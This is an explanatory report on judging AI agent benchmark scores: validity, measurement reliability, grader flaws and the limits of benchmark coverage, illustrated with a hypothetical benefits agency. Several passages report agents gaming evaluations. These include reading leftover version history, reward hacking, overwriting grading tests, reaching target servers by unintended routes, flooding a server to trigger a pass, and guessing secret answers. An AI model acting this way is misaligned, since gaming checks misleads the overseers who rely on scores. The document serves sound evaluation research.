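# Validity and reliability in AI agent evaluations: how to judge a benchmark score before basing policy on it

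## What agent evaluations measure, and the two questions to ask of a score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and acting on an environment such as a database or a website. In an agent evaluation, evaluators give the agent a set of tasks and count how many it completes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that different agents can take. Its headline score is the number people quote, usually the percentage of tasks passed.

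Specialists disagree about what counts as an agent. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a report on a Brookings Institution workshop, found that some definitions stress tool use, others the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others continual learning. They prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree and to ask what a given system can do. That is probably the right approach for anyone reading a test score. The label matters less than the fact that the system takes actions with effects, because those actions cause most of the difficulty in testing.

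### How an evaluation runs

In a hypothetical case, a government agency is choosing an agent to process benefit claims. It tests two agents, A and B, once on each of the same 50 tasks. Agent A passes 36 (72%) and agent B passes 32 (64%).

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, defines each of those tasks as a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. One task might be a housing claim with a payslip, a tenancy agreement and a date of birth that does not match the agency's records. The agent passes if it asks the claimant about the date and then awards the right sum.

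The environment is whatever the agent can inspect and change during the test. Here it would be a copy of the case-management system, filled with fictional claimants. Every attempt should start from a clean copy. Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some of the company's internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. When the model writes a request to look up a claimant, the harness runs the query and returns the result. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out. The harness can determine whether an ability shows up at all. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model may finish a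 long task in a harness that preserves its progress and retries failed actions, yet never complete it in a simpler one. The agency's 72% applies to product A as the vendor configured it, and the same model might score differently in another harness.

The agent then makes an attempt, called a trial. It reads the claim, calls a tool, looks at the result, chooses its next action, and continues until it stops or reaches its time or text limit. The full record of these steps is called the transcript.

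A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, decides whether the attempt passed. Programs are cheap and consistent, but they tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A language model can judge whether a letter to a claimant explains the decision, but its verdicts vary and someone has to check them against expert judgment. Human experts are slow and expensive. For any grader, it matters a good deal whether it checks what the agent reported or what the agent did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

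Last, the evaluator averages the results, counting each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, so 36 passes out of 50 give a score of 0.72. Wrongly refusing a claimant lowers the score exactly as much as misprinting a reference number in a letter.

### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

A simple chatbot test has one prompt, one answer and one judgment, whereas an agent takes many steps, and a mistake in one can affect later ones. If processing a claim takes 20 independent steps, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time but never recovers from a mistake, it completes 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, of its claims. At 95% per step, it completes about 36%. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation is oversimplified, but it explains how a small change in a tool or an instruction can change a score substantially.

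Agents also find solutions that a test's designers did not foresee. In a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. Whether this is a fault in the test depends on whose interests the test is meant to represent, and a benefits agency might well want such a solution to count as a failure.

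Agent evaluations also have more parts that can go wrong. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the unchanged model scored 95%. Because the repairs and the new harness were introduced together, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

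When a task involves conversation, evaluators often have a second language model play the customer, which can also affect the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of agent testing, cites an experiment on retail tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That is larger than the 8-point gap between Agents A and B.

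Partly because of such difficulties, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document. It says that many of the same practices apply to agents, but that agents raise extra issues, including how the harness is designed and how the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent acts, is configured.

### Validity and measurement reliability

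Two questions apply to any score: does the test measure what the claim requires, and would measuring again give much the same number? Designers of educational and psychological tests have worked on both for over a century, under the names validity and reliability.

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. By this definition, no test is valid in itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which involves abilities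 the problems hardly test. Similarly, the agency could cite the 72% as evidence that "Agent A can process complete housing claims" or that "Agent A can do a claims officer's job", but the second claim needs far more support. A test's construct is what it is meant to measure, such as the ability to process housing claims or reason about mathematics. Several kinds of evidence can support the claim that a test captures its construct.

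Measurement reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the measurement were repeated. NCME calls it "reliability/precision" and associates it with freedom from random error. Assessing it requires deciding what counts as a repetition. The agency could run the same 50 tasks again, write 50 new tasks to the same specification, or ask a different expert to grade the old transcripts. A score might stay the same under one of these repetitions and change under another.

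A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Caban summarizes an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline tasks. The same could happen in the agency's test. If an officer should refuse 19 of the 50 claims, and the grader checks only that the correct sum has left the account, which for those claims is nothing, then an agent that never opens a file will score 19 out of 50, or 38%, on every run. Caban uses the phrase "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing" for a related case, in which graders agree perfectly about conversations with an unrealistic simulated customer.

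The opposite failure is to test the right thing on too few cases to get a reliable score. The agency could draw five real claims at random from last month's intake and have senior caseworkers grade every decision. If the agent would handle 70% of all such claims correctly, it will get all five right about 17% of the time, and two or fewer right about 16% of the time. So about one time in three, the agency would get the false impression that the agent is flawless or that it fails most of its work.

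Adding more tasks and attempts reduces random error but not systematic error, which pushes scores consistently in one direction. With ten thousand more claims of the same mix and the same grader, the idle agent would still score about 38%, and that score would just be more precise. Validity and reliability also conflict somewhat in practice. Open-ended tasks with human graders are often closer to real work than tests with a single fixed answer, but their scores are often noisier. An evaluator may reasonably accept some noise for the sake of realism, but a score that varies widely cannot support any conclusion that depends on its value.

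### Agent reliability is something else

The literature also uses "reliability" for a property of the agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a stated period and in stated conditions. The definition comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, and appears in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the institute is now revising. NIST lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The phrase refers to AI systems, but a reader who comes from educational testing could easily think it refers to tests.

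Agent reliability is how dependably the agent itself behaves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft federal guidance on benchmark testing, argues that an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time does not reliably succeed at it. The study behind that comment, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering. It divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, which here means only a limit on how much harm a failure does. The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

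Agent A's average score of 72% doesn't show which claims it fails, or whether it fails the same ones every time. If its 14 failures all involve self-employed claimants, and the same claims fail every time, the agency can send those claims to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. If any claim may fail on any day, somebody has to check them all.

An erratic agent can have a very reliable score. If an agent passes any claim with a probability of one half, its score over 10,000 attempts will nearly always land within about a point of 50%. Conversely, an agent that always treats identical claims the same way can get an unreliable score from a ten-task test, because the result depends on which ten tasks the evaluator picked. Caban uses "reliability" mostly for agreement between graders, which is one ingredient of measurement reliability, whereas Rabanser and colleagues use it for the agent's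 behavior. A vendor that calls its agent "reliable" may have evidence for either, so it is worth asking which.

### What rests on the scores

Governments use evaluation results to buy AI systems, set risk thresholds, inform decisions about releasing new models, and forecast. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes a NIST center's agreement to support testing for USAi, the platform through which US federal agencies adopt AI. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A developer whose model falls in the higher class takes on significantly more obligations. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models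 remains hidden* (2026). Forecasters extrapolate from measures such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a set success rate. The evaluation group METR first put that figure at roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 hours once reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut without doing the intended task. An error like that on a research leaderboard causes some embarrassment, and the next round of results can correct it. But a procurement contract may run for years, a wrong classification changes a company's legal duties or leaves a dangerous model without them, and a claimant wrongly refused by an agent had no say in which test was used.

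### What 36 out of 50 leaves open

The agency's position is plausible, since the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already uses AI in handling veterans' claims. VA officials say the technology will not replace human claims processors, while Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, has relayed reports from staff that it produces incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

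What the invented agency knows is that, in one run each, A passed four more tasks than B. It cannot yet conclude:

- that A is the better agent. Four tasks separate the two, and the confidence interval around each score, a range that expresses its uncertainty, would be wide. The totals do not even show how often the agents differed: they may have split on as few as 4 of the 50 tasks or as many as 32.
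- that A would pass 36 again tomorrow, or that it would pass the same 36.
- that A handled 36 claims correctly. So far the agency has only the grader's word for it.
- that A will get 72% of real claims right. This depends on how closely the 50 tasks resemble the agency's intake, including the incomplete and contradictory files.
- that A contains the better model. The lead may come from the harness, in which case the vendor's next software update could erase it.
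- that A's failures are tolerable. Fourteen delays and fourteen wrongful refusals give the same score.
- that 72% is good or bad for this work, since nobody has measured how the agency's own officers do on the same tasks.
- that either agent is fit for use. This turns partly on the job that the agency has in mind: an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person and still be inadequate for working alone, as the Princeton University researchers note, and neither A nor B has reached 90%.

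## Matching the test to the claim

Whether 36 passes out of 50 is good evidence depends on what the agency wants to conclude from it. A careful reader therefore starts with the claim, before looking at the tasks, the grader or the statistics. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues) describes a procedure for this. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief drawn from that paper, presents the procedure as three questions: what exactly is someone claiming about the system, what did they test, and what evidence connects the test to the claim?

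It helps to know first whether the claim is about something people can measure directly or something they can only infer. The paper calls the first a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, and the second a construct, such as reasoning. "Agent A sends the correct award letter in 72% of test cases" is a claim about a criterion. That percentage can't settle on its own whether "Agent A understands housing law", because understanding is a construct.

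Then the reader compares the claim with the test. Sometimes both concern the same thing, but more often the evaluator has measured one thing and wants to make a claim about another. Suppose the agency has records of enough agents that did both a public customer-service benchmark and benefit claims, and finds that agents with high benchmark scores also make few errors on benefit claims. It can then use an agent's benchmark score to predict how well it will handle benefit claims. Without those records, the agency would have to argue that the benchmark measures a general skill at following policy and that handling benefit claims requires the same skill, and either assumption could be wrong.

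### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence into five kinds.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers what the claim covers. If the agency's 50 tasks test only the decision on entitlement, they are a poor basis for concluding that an agent can process benefit claims, because officers also chase missing documents, record their reasons and notify the claimant. A test can also score things outside the claim, as when an agent makes the right award but fails the task because it saved the letter in the wrong file format.

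Criterion validity is how closely scores agree with a standard people already have reason to trust. The paper calls it concurrent validity when both measurements are taken at the same time. For example, the agency could give Agent A the exam it uses to certify new officers. Predictive validity is how well scores predict later results, such as the error rate auditors find in the agent's decisions over the following six months.

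Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the abstract property it names, and only that property. Suppose a planning test asks an agent to book a trip within a budget. If the agent can pass by trying every flight in turn, the score partly measures persistence. The paper divides construct validity into three parts. Structural validity requires the parts of the test to relate to each other as the theory of planning predicts. Convergent validity requires agents that do well on the test to do well on other planning tests. Discriminant validity requires the score not to correlate strongly with measures of unrelated abilities, such as reading long instructions.

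External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Caban reports that the experiment with simulated shoppers mentioned earlier compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Testing with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. A benefits agent tested only with simulated claimants could do considerably worse with some real ones.

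Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. The brief stresses results that systematically disadvantage certain groups, and the paper also discusses incentives to game the test. For instance, if the agency paid vendors by the number of claims closed, a vendor could raise its score by making the agent refuse doubtful cases quickly.

All five kinds of validity matter for any claim, but a modest claim satisfies some of them almost automatically. For a claim about exactly what the evaluator measured, the main work is to show that the tasks adequately cover the subject of the claim and that the result holds in the intended setting. A claim about a different observable result also needs evidence of criterion validity. A claim about an abstract ability needs evidence of all five, especially construct validity.

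This differs from the dominant view in psychometrics, associated with Samuel Messick, which treats every kind of validity as an aspect of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues side with Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 for matching the evidence to the use of the test. On their view, a test that predicts college algebra results is valid for that purpose even if nobody can agree whether it measures "mathematical reasoning" or "pattern recognition". This suits a public buyer, who usually cares more about results than theory. With AI products, though, if the agency doesn't know why a score predicts good casework, it has little reason to expect the prediction to hold for the vendor's next model.

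### A science test and a claim about reasoning

The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a search engine is not enough to answer them. According to the policy brief, the benchmark has 448 questions, and experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. GPQA does not test agents, but the difficulty it illustrates also applies to them. Anthropic, among others, has presented GPQA results as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning".

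The researchers consider three claims that someone might draw from a high GPQA score.

The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The benchmark mostly supports this claim, because experts curated the questions and the gap between expert and non-expert scores suggests that they require specialized knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues would still like a systematic check of which subfields the questions cover.

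The broader claim that a model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized scientific fields requires caution. GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering, and its multiple-choice format may miss the deeper analysis that an open question would require. Results from real graduate exams would help support the claim, especially if GPQA scores predicted them.

The benchmark largely fails to support the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning abilities. The evidence would have to cover many types of reasoning, agree with established reasoning tests, extend to tasks such as logic puzzles and philosophical argument, and separate reasoning from knowledge and memory. GPQA compared the models with people who could use Google, which helps to rule out simple lookup, but those people had a time limit, which may have made the questions harder for them in a way unrelated to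 reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that these verdicts are their own judgment, and the verdicts rest only on evidence in the original GPQA paper. The brief says GPQA shows that its results generalize to other graduate-level assessments, but the longer paper calls this unverified for lack of a comparison with other science tests. The longer paper is probably safer to rely on, since it identifies the missing comparison.

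Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) have since put the distinction between reasoning and knowledge to a larger empirical test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. If reasoning and knowledge tests measured different things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. So a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark gives little reason, by itself, to credit a model with reasoning rather than knowledge.

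One of the study's examples, the social bias benchmark BBQ, matters for public policy. In BBQ, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. In the study, BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than other bias benchmarks did. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models, so a buyer could easily take it for evidence of fairness when it mostly reflects general ability.

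There are two reasons to be cautious about these correlations. Developers tend to improve many abilities at once, so tests of different abilities can rank models in the same order, and the analysis does not correct for this. Desai and colleagues also left out multi-turn tasks to save computing, so they have no direct evidence on agent benchmarks. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of agent benchmarks at this scale.

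### How often designers define what they measure

A reader can't compare a test with a claim unless the test's designers say what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often they do. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

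The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering the ability being measured, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the ability, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the articles (78.2% × 52.2%) had a definition that specialists widely accept.

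Other results concern the evidence:

- 53.4% of the articles offered some argument or evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 32.4% with human performance.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

A contested definition is sometimes unavoidable. People disagree about what harmlessness is, for example, but a benchmark designer can state which definition the test uses so that readers can decide whether it fits. Abilities that combine several skills are also difficult to test. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their subject as a combination of this kind. One of their examples is "agentic capabilities", which include recognizing what a user wants and producing output that software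 can read. They recommend measuring such components separately. The agency would then know whether Agent A failed a claim because it misread the payslip or because it sent a badly formatted database request, which a software engineer might fix in an afternoon.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of the six conferences, and it ends in 2024, before many current agent benchmarks existed. Practice may have improved since. Still, disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as the one in statistical testing.

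### What existing benchmarks leave out

A well-defined benchmark may still omit what a regulator needs to know. A Code of Practice sets out the extra duties of developers whose models the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. It lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioral tendencies, or propensities, that developers should consider. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) matched 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to that list. Large developers commonly used five of the six. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer set of expert questions, added to see whether it covered the list better.

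A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the matching. To check it, the researchers labeled 597 questions themselves and compared the results. Agreement beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is good for a task with this much room for interpretation. The questions were very unevenly distributed over the capabilities:

| Capability in the Code of Practice | Questions out of 194,955 |
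|---|---|
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research and development | 0 |

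There were also no questions on two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them. Most of the questions fell under a tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. That figure can mislead, since it includes 88,648 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. The classifier counted them mainly because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. The high count for several media is also misleading, since most of those questions only describe an image or a diagram in words.

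So high scores on these six benchmarks can't show that a model is unable to evade human oversight, because none of their questions cover it. The study is weaker as a description of AI testing in general, because it covers only six question-and-answer benchmarks and excludes coding tests. Its survey of company reports lists a biosecurity test, SecureBio, that OpenAI and Anthropic use but that is not among the six. The study also acknowledges that companies commission specialized and often confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR. Caban nevertheless describes the zeros as holding for "the entire public benchmark corpus", a much broader claim than six benchmarks can support. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, more cautiously describes safety benchmarks as still in development, with various initiatives emerging for the code's main risk categories.

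For a public buyer the gap is of another kind. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, derived their criteria from research on public administration and automation. A good benchmark, in their view, should:

- consist of meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do
- use realistic tasks, in roughly the proportions in which they occur at work
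- test work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal and procedural requirements
- report cost
- report fairness, for instance by comparing results for different groups of people.

The emphasis on whole processes comes from failures such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud. Studies of such failures often find that the designers concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

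The researchers collected about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and had a language model label each one against these criteria. No benchmark met them all. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost figures and 1.9% reported fairness measures, but only one reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a process specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security, none of which is close to benefit claims.

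The model's labels are more reliable for some criteria than for others. The researchers labeled 54 papers by hand as a check. On whether a benchmark follows a process, the model's labels matched theirs poorly, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers argue that the model was more generous than the human labelers, so it is unlikely to have missed a benchmark that meets every criterion. That holds for process and realism. But the model was stricter about public-sector relevance, marking 15.2% of the sample as relevant where people marked 23.5%, so more than eight benchmarks may well be suitable. The main result is more reliable, because only one paper in the whole collection reported both cost and fairness, and the model's labels for cost matched the human labels completely.

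A public body need not ignore every benchmark that falls short. Rystrøm and colleagues set out their criteria as an ideal and did not consider how hard they would be to meet. They also say that general tests of office work can be informative. An agency can measure the cost per claim itself in a few days. A measure of fairness is harder to add afterward, because the test needs enough claimants from each group to compare the groups.

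### Three claims about Agent A

The agency might want to make the following claims about Agent A. Each goes further than the one before.

The claim "Agent A, as now configured, correctly processes most claims of the kinds in our test" is about what the agency measured. To support it, the agency needs a written specification of the benefits and complications that the 50 tasks cover, and an experienced officer's confirmation that the tasks are realistic. It also needs to check that a pass means the work was really done, and to estimate the uncertainty in a score from 50 tasks. If these hold up, the test is a reasonable basis for the claim, and the agency doesn't need a theory of administrative competence.

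"Agent A will correctly process most of the claims we receive." Now the mix of cases matters a great deal. Suppose that 40 of the test files are complete and 10 have missing or contradictory documents. Agent A passes 32 of the complete files (80%) and 4 of the difficult ones (40%), which gives its 36 passes. Agent B passes 25 of the complete files (62.5%) and 7 of the difficult ones (70%), which gives its 32. If half of the agency's real intake is difficult, the expected success rates are:

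- Agent A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%
- Agent B: 0.5 × 62.5% + 0.5 × 70% = 66.25%

B would then be the better choice, although it scored lower on the test. Ten difficult files are far too few to rely on, so these rates are only an illustration. But they show why the agency should draw test files at random from recent intake, or at least reweight the results to match it. The agency also needs evidence from outside the test, such as a trial in which officers check the agent's decisions on live claims. It should also compare results for claimants with different languages, disabilities and types of employment.

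To test the claim that "Agent A has the judgment to do a claims officer's job," evaluators first have to define judgment, which is a construct. The definition might include noticing that two documents conflict, deciding which to believe, applying a rule that leaves room for discretion, and recognizing when to pass a case to a colleague. Each part needs its own tasks. Supervisors could then grade several agents' files without knowing who wrote them. If the agents with the highest test scores also get the highest grades, that is convergent evidence. For discriminant evidence, the agency could rewrite the same claims in plainer or more confusing language without changing the facts. If the scores shift a lot, the test is partly measuring how well the agent reads.

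Even then the claim would be hard to establish. When the agency hires a person, it relies on long experience of which human abilities go together. Someone who can weigh conflicting payslips, for example, can normally also tell when a caller is distressed. Measurement theorists call an explicit map of such connections a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues note that no such map exists for AI. If one did, it might not resemble the human one. Passing the officers' exam is therefore weaker evidence of an agent's other abilities than of an applicant's.

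Narrowing a claim is often easier than building a better test. The agency needs only the second claim, not the third, to decide which agent to buy, and the first might be enough for a pilot in which officers review every decision.

### Can any test be valid enough?

A vendor might object that these standards are impossible to meet. No test covers every case, predicts every outcome and isolates a single ability, so a critic can always find a reason to reject a result. A skeptic could argue from the same premise that benchmark scores are worthless. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) comes fairly close to the skeptic's view when it says that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance. It proposes continuing evaluation with a basis in law.

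Both arguments treat validity as something a test either has or lacks. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl rejected that idea in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." GPQA scores are decent evidence of how well a model answers science questions, even though they are weak evidence of how well it reasons. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore grade each claim as reasonable, doubtful or insufficiently supported, where "reasonable" means only that someone has addressed the obvious risks.

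Some theorists don't accept that validity depends on the claim. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that it is a property of the test, which is valid if the attribute exists and causes the scores to vary. That definition seems natural for an established physical quantity such as temperature, but a buyer who applied it to "agentic capability" would need a theory that nobody has. The claim-based view is therefore more useful here, whichever is right in principle.

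The claim-based view has a weakness. If validity comes in degrees, a vendor can describe any flaw as a limitation and carry on. Small flaws also compound. Caban gives an example in which the tasks preserve 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%. If the losses are independent, 42% of the signal remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rough model and could not obtain a figure for grading in any of the benchmarks he examined, so the percentages are not measurements. The example still shows why a test should not be accepted just because each part looks fairly good.

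How much evidence a claim needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. Salaudeen and colleagues would demand strict evidence and independent replication for a claim about medical triage, and much less for one about puzzle games. Similarly, a claim about an agent that drafts letters for an officer to sign needs less evidence than a claim about one that stops somebody's rent payments. The agency can write down what result would change its mind before it sees the scores, so that it doesn't lower the standard afterwards. The policy brief similarly proposes that governments require developers to state, before a system goes into use in a critical area such as healthcare, which claims its evaluations are meant to support and why they are valid evidence for those claims.

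## Checking that a pass means the task was done

Each of Agent A's 36 passes is a grader's verdict. The passes are evidence about processing benefits only if the agent properly handled every claim that the grader passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this assumption into two conditions.

Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the designers want to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if and only if it has completed the task. Suppose a test file for a housing claim contains the amount that the officer originally awarded. An agent can copy that amount without knowing any housing rules, and the grader will be right to pass it, but the task lacks task validity. If the agent instead pays the wrong amount, and the grader passes it because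 the right one appears somewhere in the letter, the test lacks outcome validity. The agency would fix the first problem by changing the file and the second by changing the grader.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won awards at academic conferences. They wrote a checklist based on the known faults in these benchmarks, good practice in software testing and their own experience, then applied it to ten of the 17. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting of results, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge.

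The researchers then ran experiments to see how much some of the faults mattered:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success when the customer's request is impossible | An idle agent scores 38% |
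| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores for correct code about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

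The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are scores a useless agent could get, while those for KernelBench and OSWorld are errors in the scores of agents that did real work. An agent that never touches SWE-Lancer's test files may still get a roughly accurate score, but a buyer can't tell from the score alone whether the agent touched them.

### How an idle agent passed 38% of the airline tasks

In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses. The grader then compares the airline's database with the correct final state, which after a refusal is the same as the starting state.

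An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged. It therefore passes every impossible task and fails the rest, scoring 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, which tried to serve the customers, scored 35%. The idle agent would gain little on the retail tasks, because only 6% of them are impossible.

The grader is right about the database in all these cases. But an agent can leave a database unchanged without knowing any airline rules, so Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity. They also list it under their checks on graders, because a better grader could have detected the problem by checking for evidence that the agent had read the booking.

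Impossible tasks are worth keeping in a test because agents often act when they should not. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models reports of software bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. A benefits agency has the same reason to keep claims that an officer should refuse. It can require the agent to give the correct ground for refusal and report results for these claims separately from the rest. If 19 of the 50 test claims call for refusal and Agent A passed all 19, it passed only 17 of the other 31, or 55%.

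### What the checklist changed

Much of the checklist is routine. Designers should fix the versions of the tools, remove anything left over from earlier attempts, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and avoid live websites that may change. They should also run a program known to solve each task, and investigate odd results, such as an agent that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones.

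Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security flaws. In one type of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a condition is true, then learns about its contents from how long the reply takes. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated the success rate by 32.5 points. In another type of attack, trial agents passed every time, which led the suspicious researchers to discover that agents could contact the target server directly over the local network without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by a further 10%.

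This is the paper's only before-and-after test, and applying a checklist once does not find every problem. US government evaluators later reported another loophole in their own version of CVE-Bench.

### Passes through a shortcut

Those evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used language models to search its old test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each successful case. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The model does not have to break an explicit rule or know that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* to the review explains that measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, because any unintended solution means the test is measuring something else.

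CAISI distinguishes grader gaming, which is close to what most researchers call reward hacking, from solution contamination. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. CAISI explains that the model passed because the scoring system checked only whether the specified effect had occurred.

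At least 4.8% of CAISI's CVE-Bench runs succeeded through grader gaming, compared with at least 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. The true rates could be higher, since the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts at gaming were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, but none guessed correctly.

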